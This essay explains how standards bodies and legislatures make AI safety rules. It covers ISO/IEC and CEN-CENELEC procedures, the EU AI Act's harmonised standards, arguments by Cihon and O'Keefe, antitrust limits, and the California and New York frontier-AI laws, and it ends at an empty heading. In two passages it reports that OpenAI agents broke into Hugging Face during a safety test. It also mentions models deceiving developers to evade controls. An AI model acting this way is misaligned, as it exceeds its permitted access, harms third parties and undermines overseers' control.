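# Standards Bodies and Legislatures as Makers of AI Safety Rules

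## How standards and laws are made, and how laws come to rely on standards

Rules for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) come from two main sources, legislatures and standards bodies. Legislatures pass laws, and public agencies write regulations under them. These laws and regulations bind everyone within a territory, and regulators and courts can punish breaches. Standards bodies, most of them private organisations with an international membership, bring experts together to agree on technical documents that companies can choose to follow. Researchers, officials and companies disagree about how much each source should contribute to AI rules, especially for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Product safety laws have relied on private standards for decades, as does the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

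### What a standard is

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or gives guidance for a product, a process or an organisation. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding.

The most important distinction for safety is between process standards and performance standards. A process standard covers how an organisation manages risk, including who is responsible, what staff must assess and record, and when they must review it. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, is a process standard, and an auditor can certify a company against it without testing any of the company's models. A performance standard covers what a product must achieve and how to check that it does. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of the American federal standard for child car seats, which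 runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers wash the dummies' clothes.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, uses a finer division, with separate categories for terminology, measurement and the interfaces between systems. Measurement standards are easy to confuse with performance standards, but they describe how to test a property, such as the robustness of a neural network, and may leave the pass mark to somebody else. Fort found that, as of 2024, AI standards work had begun with terminology and was moving on to management processes, with little yet done on measurement, testing or performance. This is roughly the order one would expect, because a committee can agree on how a company should keep its risk register long before anyone knows what test score makes a model safe.

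### The main bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a private federation of national standards bodies, one per country, and writes standards in almost every field. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same for electrical and electronic technology. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and had 48 more in preparation, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public standards portal, Portail Qualité. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also writes AI standards, though Fort notes that its participants are disproportionately American.

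CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are the national bodies of the EU countries and several neighbours, including Britain. They set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and it writes the European standards for the AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by contrast, is a US government agency. It wrote its AI Risk Management Framework itself, after several open calls for comment, and companies use the framework voluntarily.

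### How an ISO/IEC standard comes about

Under the joint ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a national body that wants to work actively on a committee's subject becomes a participating member and must vote. Other national bodies may observe.

| Stage | What happens | Test for moving on | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | Two-thirds of those voting in favour, and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) offering experts | 12 weeks |
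| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
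| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final text | Same thresholds as at enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | None | Up to 6 weeks |

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after an attempt to reconcile the arguments. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto and can only appeal. In the enquiry and approval votes, a vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a country that objects to a draft on principle has to put its objection in technical form.

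The proposal vote, one round of committee comments and the two final votes take a total of 38 weeks at their shortest usual lengths, not counting drafting. The chair can shorten this by skipping the committee stage if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. A committee can also issue a lesser document, such as a Technical Specification, when a subject is still developing. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Fort writes that committees typically revise a published standard every five years, though they may start sooner.

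Companies and individuals cannot join ISO directly. They participate through a national body, such as the British Standards Institution or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which nominates experts to working groups and casts the country's vote. The experts act in a personal capacity, and the Directives make national bodies responsible for taking account of all relevant interests in their countries. There are still considerable practical barriers to taking part. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites membership fees, application procedures and the opacity of the work to outsiders, and adds that people with the right expertise usually already work in industry.

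Employers generally cover their experts' time and travel for standards work, and national bodies pay dues to ISO and IEC, which also earn royalties from selling standards. A single document can cost hundreds of pounds. In Europe, public money supports some groups that industry would not fund. The European Commission, the EU's executive, told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that its yearly grants for standards work of all kinds averaged €1.37 million to the consumer association ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, received €1.65 million.

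### How statutes and agency rules come about

A statute begins as a bill. In the US Congress, committees hear evidence and amend the text. Both chambers must then pass it in identical form, and the president signs or vetoes it. A two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto. In the EU, the Commission proposes most laws, and the elected European Parliament must agree on a text with the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The AI Act took from April 2021 to May 2024 to pass.

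Legislatures seldom write the technical detail themselves, and instead give an agency limited power to fill it in. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency ordinarily publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with its reasons. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency went beyond its statute or acted arbitrarily. In the EU, a law can empower the Commission to adopt comparable secondary rules, and the Parliament and the member states can check its use of that power to varying degrees.

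Standards are drafted less publicly than laws. CEN and CENELEC circulate working documents only among participating bodies, and outsiders normally first see a text at public enquiry. The consequences of noncompliance also differ. Breaking a statute or an agency rule brings penalties, while a company that ignores a voluntary standard may lose a certificate or a customer, or find in a negligence case that the court treats the standard as a measure of reasonable care.

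Political scientists have terms for comparing such different procedures. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds on which people accept a rule that binds them. **Input legitimacy** means that the people affected by the rule had a say in it, directly or through representatives. **Output legitimacy** means that the rule solves the problem. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, also called **process legitimacy**, which means that the procedure for turning input into results was open, fair and accountable. A statute relies heavily on input, since voters can remove the people who passed it. A standards body has no voters, and relies on its members' expertise (output) and on safeguards such as the duty to respond to every comment and the right of appeal (process). Schmidt argued that a good procedure cannot make up for missing input or poor results,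 while a secretive or biased one can discredit both.

### Incorporation by reference in the United States

American law usually adopts a standard by naming it in a regulation. An agency requires a product or workplace to conform to the named standard, and that private document then binds as if the regulation contained its full text. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies rather than government-made ones, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses a government-made standard must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's staff. OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, contains the instructions for agencies and defines a consensus body as one that is open, balances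 interests, follows due process, allows appeals and decides by consensus.

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, three researchers in AI governance, describe how industry practices usually make their way into regulation. Safety specialists in an industry informally converge on good practices, a private body turns some of these into standards, and a regulation incorporates the suitable standards. International bodies then try to align standards across countries. The researchers do not claim that this is the best way to regulate, and they note that the federal government can still write its own standards.

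Incorporated standards can fall behind a fast-moving technology because an agency incorporates one named edition, and newer editions are not binding until the agency amends its regulation. For this reason, the workplace safety regulator, which often refers to ANSI standards, has to keep updating its rules.

### Harmonised standards in the European Union

The EU has used another method since 1985. A product safety law states "essential requirements" in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards written at the Commission's request by CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart, ETSI. If the Commission finds a standard satisfactory, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Products that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements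 the standard covers.

In Europe, the standard stays voluntary, which is the main difference from American practice. A US agency can make a standard mandatory by incorporating it into a regulation. A European manufacturer may comply with the law in another way, but then has to show that it has done so.

### An example: accuracy and robustness in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Accuracy is, roughly, how often the system's outputs are right. Robustness is how well it holds up under errors, faults and unexpected conditions. Providers must state the accuracy of their systems in the instructions for use, but the Act gives no figure for an appropriate level and no test for determining it. Harmonised standards are supposed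 to provide these.

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first standardisation request in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an appeal for experts to join the drafting, lists accuracy and robustness separately, as items six and seven of the request. The 2025 request concerns high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI, the EU relies for now on a voluntary Code of Practice.

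A working group of JTC 21 first covered accuracy and robustness in one draft, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a European standard still in preparation). In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which follows the committee's work, reported that the editor had answered the members' comments, that the group had spent two days in January on requests to reconsider those answers, and that the draft was about to go to the Commission. But by July, Portail Qualité listed part 2 of the series as a standard on transparency. In the catalogue of DIN, Germany's national standards body, the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for part 4 covers accuracy and the entry for part 5 covers robustness. Both projects began on 4 August 2026. The committee seems to have split the draft in two and started each half as a new project, which is one sign that the programme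 has run well behind schedule.

**Public enquiry and vote.** Related drafts have already reached later stages. The part on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page. At this stage, national bodies collect comments in their own countries and then vote. ISO gives every country an equal vote, while the European count also weights countries by population. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed on both measures when its enquiry closed in January 2026. Too few national bodies supported it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. National bodies and others had sent in 1,288 comments, and ETUC reported that the working group set aside five days in London in March for disputes over the editor's replies. The standard was later approved, and by July it had been published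 as EN 18286:2026.

**Commission assessment.** The European Commission starts assessing standards before the final text is ready. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in early 2026, with no vote and no part in the drafting, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission would check every draft standard for the AI Act before its public enquiry. According to the Commission, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests must be reproducible, and the requirements must concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. These criteria are demanding for accuracy because they require something close to a performance standard, and the field has produced few of those.

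The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, and rejected it because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their purpose and their idea of risk. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act treats it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risk well in ISO's sense and still sell a system that harms people's health or rights, which is why JTC 21 had to write a new standard, EN 18286.

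**Citation and presumption.** A harmonised standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*; after that, EU courts treat it as part of EU law. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC expected the quality management standard to be cited later in 2026. If standards on accuracy and robustness were also cited, the maker of the recruitment software could run the tests they describe, document the results and rely on the presumption. An authority that still thought the software too inaccurate would have to show why. Without a cited standard, the maker has to make its own case that its error rate is "appropriate", and the authority might disagree. An annex in each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the law, and the presumption applies only to the requirements matched there.

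After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it falls short of the law, and the European Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If there is no adequate standard, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications". The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

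## The case for working through standards bodies

Researchers who want standards bodies to make AI safety rules usually start from the fact that companies develop and sell AI across borders, while a legislature governs one territory. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI, made the fullest early version of this argument. He feared that governments would compete for AI companies by offering incentives and light oversight. He conceded that such races to the bottom are uncommon, because companies and policies move more slowly than people assume, but he thought the stakes in AI were high enough to overcome that inertia.

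### What Cihon wanted standards to achieve

Among other goals, Cihon wanted to spread safe methods, such as designs that let a system fail without doing damage, to laboratories around the world that paid no attention to safety. He also wanted to build trust between states and between laboratories. A laboratory that publicly commits to a known standard gives its rivals some information about how it works without publishing research that others might misuse. Cihon took the idea of partial openness from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cihon also expected modest early agreements on definitions and measurements to make stricter ones easier. For example, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

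Cihon also argued that common standards would make AI development more efficient by lowering trade barriers and sparing companies duplicated work. He acknowledged that many people who worry about AI safety would see faster development as a drawback. He replied that enforced safety standards and greater trust among developers would reduce the pressure to race, so much of his case depends on enforcement.

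Cihon preferred existing bodies to a new agency because campaigners and companies tend to achieve more when they work within structures that states already use. If governments later created a specialised AI agency, it could adopt the standards already written. The existing bodies also already included the two main rivals, the United States and China. Cihon's *AI & Global Governance*, a 2019 blog post for the United Nations University, describes how both countries sought to lead SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. They settled on an American secretariat, a chair who worked for the Chinese company Huawei in the United States, and a first meeting in Beijing.

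Cihon's other reason was that these bodies give experts influence. A researcher who testifies to a legislature has no control over what legislators do with the testimony, and one who joins a regulator usually has to give up research. A researcher on a standards committee can keep doing research while helping to write the text, and objections there need technical reasons. Cihon wrote that standards bodies "offer an efficient venue for engagement" for someone seeking the greatest effect on regulation worldwide. He noted in passing that some safety researchers feared public debate would harm their cause, which made a committee even more attractive.

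### How voluntary standards come to bind

Cihon distinguished network standards, which companies adopt out of self-interest, from enforced standards, which need outside pressure. Each company that adopts a network standard gains when others adopt it too, so nobody has to force a manufacturer to use the same Wi-Fi protocol as everyone else. An enforced standard makes a company pay for something, such as cutting pollution, that mostly benefits other people, so each company does better by leaving the effort to its competitors. Both kinds can apply to products or to the way an organisation works.

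| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network standard** | Wi-Fi protocols | ISO 9001, on quality management |
| **Enforced standard** | CE marking for products sold in Europe | ISO 14001, on environmental management |

Most safety standards belong in the lower row. Cihon listed several sources of pressure that could make companies follow them:

- **Trade law.** The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to use international standards where effective and appropriate ones exist, and a country can challenge another's rules for departing from them.
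- **National regulation.** Governments can make a standard compulsory by citing it.
- **Purchasing.** Project managers at the US Department of Defense can write a standard into a call for bids and then into the contract. Multinational companies make similar demands of their suppliers.
- **Liability and insurance.** Following a standard can help a company defend a lawsuit or lower its premiums.
- **Lobbying by companies already under a rule.** After the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, the chemical company DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same limits.

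Cihon's best evidence that working through standards bodies can succeed is ISO 14001, an environmental standard. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet companies in most countries have sought it. He admitted that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems, and advised readers to expect similarly partial results in AI.

These pressures are weaker for activities further from a sale. The trade agreement covers products and the processes tied to them, but not fundamental research, and few disputes under it have ended successfully. A customer can ask for a certificate for the model it is buying but has little say over experiments inside the laboratory. Cihon concluded that an enforced standard for safety in basic research was unlikely to appear "without concerted effort from the AI community". This limitation is serious for frontier AI because a model can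 do harm before anyone sells it. During a safety test in 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code.

### What he asked of AI researchers

Cihon thought AI researchers had the expertise and money to influence standards, but lacked current information about the committees and experience of how they work. He advised them to join the national committees that feed into SC 42, and from there to seek places in its working groups. IEEE's groups were easier to join, but he thought SC 42 would matter more because governments already cite ISO standards in regulation. Multinational associations such as the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI companies, could apply to become liaisons. Liaisons can propose standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts, but they cannot vote.

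Researchers could also write a standard elsewhere and then bring it to ISO, as Adobe did with PDF. Microsoft did the same with its Open XML document format, and placed its own experts on several national committees that then influenced the discussion at ISO. Cihon offered this as proof that one motivated company can succeed, but it equally supports the concern that companies can steer the process.

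Cihon proposed two standards to begin with. The first would require researchers to complete a checklist before starting a project, recording what the system was meant to do, how they had made it robust and how they would monitor and control it. Later versions could define high-risk projects, require outside certification and monitor the use of large amounts of computing hardware. The second would set a consistent way to measure what AI systems can do across countries, so that future treaties had something to refer to. Cihon hoped that the routine would change attitudes, for instance if researchers had to answer a software package's questions about risks before they could train a model.

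### Preparing standards before lawmakers need them

In 2022, while NIST was still drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, O'Keefe and colleagues renewed Cihon's call and added an argument about timing. They were concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. When lawmakers decide to regulate it, they will look for safety measures they can require, and American lawmakers usually take these from published standards. They are likely to overlook good practices that exist only in research papers or in the habits of a few laboratories. Someone therefore has to turn these practices into precise requirements in advance, and O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that building a suitable new body would take several years. They warned against assuming that people could "tack on" standardisation after solving the technical problems.

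On this view, the weak point in the American path is the step from informal good practice to a written standard. Once a committee has written the standard, legislators have a text clear enough to enforce and some evidence that the industry can operate under it. O'Keefe and colleagues also saw uses for standards that never become law. Critics can judge a developer against a published minimum, smaller companies can adopt a practice without working out the details, and auditors have specific requirements to check.

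They were frank about the drawbacks:

- Industry employees fill many of the seats, which increases the risk that companies shape the rules to suit themselves.
- The system favours one uniform approach over experiments with several.
- The procedures are slow and bureaucratic, though less so than many in government.
- Private bodies are less accountable to the public than legislatures are.
- Many standards are expensive to read, although anyone can view those that US regulations incorporate.

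Only some of these problems have an obvious remedy. A standards body can publish its standards for free, but it cannot easily do without industry employees, because they are the people who know how the models work.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed investigating whether existing standards bodies were adequate and, if not, designing one devoted to advanced AI. Its bylaws and leadership would keep it focused on that subject. It would publish everything freely in several languages, start and revise standards very quickly, and provide guides to make them cheap to follow. Each standard would come with an estimate of how much it reduced the worst risks. The body would also set standards for whole organisations, so that a company could not declare its model safe just because the model met a list of requirements.

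O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted the body to be accredited by ANSI, the American national standards body, for credibility. This may be hard to combine with the rest of the design, because accreditation requires open participation, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Meeting these requirements takes time and brings in people who may not share the founders' view of which risks matter most. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that due process could delay or distract from safety work, but hoped that a specialised body could apply it faster than most.

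### Protection under antitrust law

A laboratory that delays releasing a model to run extra safety tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. The rivals could agree to run the same tests, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without considering whether they did any good.

O'Keefe and colleagues cite a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. § 4302, that keeps standards development by a qualifying body out of that category. A court must judge whether the activity was reasonable, considering its effects on competition. If the body has notified the authorities, a related section limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, rather than the three times that amount normally awarded in antitrust cases. To qualify, a body must follow the open and balanced procedures that OMB's Circular A-119 expects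 of consensus bodies.

This makes standards work a less risky way for laboratories to cooperate, but it does not make them immune from antitrust liability. The statute's definition of a standards body excludes participating companies, which remain answerable for their conduct. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give antitrust immunity to the largest American maker of steel conduit, which had helped pack a standards meeting with new members who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. Laboratories that used a safety committee to keep out a competitor would run the same risk.

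In September 2026, plaintiffs accused four AI companies of coordinating to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that the companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety, with differing degrees of protection and oversight.

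The antitrust protection for standards bodies gives AI companies some help if they want to agree on safety tests, but probably very little if they want to agree on a slowdown. Developing a common method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon looks like ordinary standards work. A joint decision to hold back new capabilities limits what customers can buy, which is the sort of harm antitrust law exists to prevent, even if the motive is safety.

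### The case from business

Companies have their own reasons to prefer standards. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents more than 45 million companies in over 170 countries, explains them in its policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025). The ICC worries mainly that countries will write incompatible AI rules. A company selling in ten markets might then have to meet ten sets of technical requirements, which is especially hard on small firms. The ICC wants governments to cite international standards in their laws and purchasing rules, and to consider accepting conformity with a standard as sufficient proof of legal compliance. It also asks for public funding and tax incentives for companies that take part in standards work.

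The concern about duplicated rules is reasonable, and Cihon shared it. But the ICC speaks for the businesses that would have to comply, and some of its recommendations serve them better than they serve safety. It wants standards to respond to "identified market needs" and "command strong business support". Cihon argued that the market will not produce the most important safety standards on its own, because each company that follows them bears a cost for other people's benefit. Requiring strong business support would tend to exclude those standards. The ICC also lists the EU's request for its own AI Act standards among the causes of fragmentation, though the Commission had found that an existing ISO standard did not meet the Act's requirements on quality management.

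The ICC concedes that standards are no substitute for the role of governments, that they often arise from the needs of developers rather than regulators, and that committees are often slow compared with AI. It maintains that committees can still respond faster than regulators.

Cameron Kerry, a former general counsel of the US Department of Commerce, defended the system in *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024). He judged the results of standards bodies to be "generally better-informed and more agile than governments". He cited participants' reports that Chinese delegates had often been constructive, and that attempts to game the process had rarely succeeded because committees mostly weed out weak proposals. But he thought AI's effects on society called for broader participation than standards bodies were used to. He proposed that foundations pay for civil society groups to attend and that standards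 bodies give the public free access to important standards.

### Whether the leading laboratories will take part

The biggest difficulty for Cihon's argument in 2019 was that few leading AI organisations took part in standards work. Of these organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on its British equivalent. IEEE's groups also had very few volunteers from leading organisations. Outsiders can't easily judge how much has changed because standards bodies disclose little about who works on a given project, and Kerry asked them to disclose more.

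In 2025 and 2026, the most visible cooperation among the laboratories took place outside these committees. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on frontier safety. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the industry would fund the body, and laboratories would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

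Other lab heads wanted a larger role for government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favoured a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, and with Sam Altman's idea of a US-led international forum. The White House considered a version of the FINRA model, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

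Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to a summary by the Chinese journalist Li Jia, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how laboratories should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not settled whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some of this work.

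The plan includes several things O'Keefe and colleagues wanted, above all a focus on frontier systems. It also revives the fear of industry capture. The founders did not expect the first round of reviews to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry told The Information that the body could become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its rules. If the body lacked the openness and balance required by the antitrust statute, it would also lose the legal protection that attracts rivals to standards work.

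The other objection comes from Cihon himself, who commented on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues that standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard". The most advanced organisations develop good practices, and standards then spread them to everyone else. This raises the minimum level of safety but changes little for the leaders, who already do what the standard requires. Cihon thought that using standards to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend would depart from this pattern, though he believed the difficulty could be overcome. He agreed that a dedicated body could make sense, and suggested setting it up through the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that gives new standards groups a ready-made legal structure.

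The objection is weaker if the leading laboratories have different strengths. One may have better security and another better tests for dangerous capabilities, so a standard built from the best practice in each area would require all of them to improve somewhere. With a shared standard, a leading laboratory might also adopt a costly precaution that it would not risk adopting alone. Neither effect helps with a danger for which no laboratory has a reliable precaution, because a committee cannot standardise a precaution that nobody has invented yet.

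A commenter on O'Keefe and colleagues' post, *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, warned that standards might slow the most responsible developers while the least responsible ignored them and won the race. That risk depends on whether anyone can make reluctant developers comply. Federal law requires most American brokers to join FINRA, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. The planned AI authority would begin without such a law, and Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its founders had not yet said what enforcement powers it would have.

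## The case for legislation and public regulators

Unlike a voluntary standard, a statute is legally binding. Legislatures can order every developer in their jurisdiction to disclose what it knows about its models, admit inspectors and pay fines, and they can protect employees who report dangers. Supporters of legislation add that elected representatives have a better claim than a committee of experts to decide how much risk the public should bear.

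### What voluntary rules leave out

Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, argued for mandatory standards because AI companies followed their own good practices unevenly. Many publish model cards, which describe how they trained and tested a model, but each company chooses what to include. Meta disclosed the pre-training data for its first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2. Several image generators had policies against election misinformation, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate found in 2024 that users could still make fake election pictures with them. Gupta accepted that standards bodies could write the requirements, as long as a legislature or an agency made them binding.

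California's lawmakers gave a similar reason for *SB 53* (2025), the first American state law on frontier AI safety. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

Standards can also do little to protect whistleblowers. A committee can recommend that companies set up a reporting channel, but it cannot forbid a gagging clause or give a dismissed employee a claim in court. SB 53 does both. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who discovers a problem by chance, have to rely on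 California's general whistleblower law.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

A test can estimate how often a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but how often is too often depends on how people weigh the model's benefits against the harm, and on who would suffer it. People would still disagree about this even if they all accepted the test results. Most of the people at risk are not customers of the developer or members of a standards committee, but many of them can vote for legislators.

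The Ada Lovelace Institute found value judgements in ordinary technical requirements. The EU's request for AI standards calls for "representative" data, and representativeness could be a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. Somebody also has to choose how thoroughly to test a system for robustness and which situations matter most. The Institute doubted that industry-led bodies had the incentives, understanding or legitimacy to make such choices.

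The Institute did not conclude that standards should avoid hard value judgements altogether. Medical standards also involve such judgements, and the Institute thought they worked because they are only one part of the system. A doctor who follows a standard may still have to answer to a court, and regulators assess new drugs before anyone can sell them. The Institute also cited the American "four-fifths rule" on employment discrimination, in which government agencies turned a judgement about fairness into a number. Under this rule of thumb, an employer may be discriminating if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group.

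Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the legal version of this argument in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected the real rule-making to happen in CEN and CENELEC because the draft's requirements were so general. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but most companies would follow them because that was cheaper and legally safer than interpreting the law themselves. CEN and CENELEC had little experience with fundamental rights, and the European Parliament had no binding veto over their standards.

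This is a strong argument about who should set the limits on risk, but a weaker defence of existing statutes, because legislatures have mostly declined to set those limits themselves.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the text with California's but kept some of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety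 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster found in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The New York penalties below come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, and the 72-hour deadline comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

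| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **Who must comply** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; heavier duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers of the same models, again with heavier duties for large ones |
| **What they publish** | A safety framework (large developers) and a transparency report with each new model | The same |
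| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules, and the Attorney General for some duties |
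| **National and international standards** | Large developers describe how they approach incorporating them | The same |

In the framework that SB 53 requires, a developer explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The legislature defined a catastrophe but left each developer to set the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous enough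 to need precautions. Supporters of legislation want elected bodies to make that political choice.

As worded, SB 53's clause on standards requires only a description, so a developer could probably comply by explaining why it follows no international standard. But the law also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if they don't. A voluntary ISO standard therefore becomes enforceable against a large developer that writes it into its framework. This is much weaker than incorporation by reference, because the company picks the standard and can drop it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

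SB 53 applies even to models that a company uses internally and has not released, which Cihon thought standards could not cover without a concerted effort by AI researchers. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries or the incident reports, though from 2027 the office will publish anonymised information about incidents each year.

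The incident rules would not clearly have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because most categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

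### What the European Commission can do

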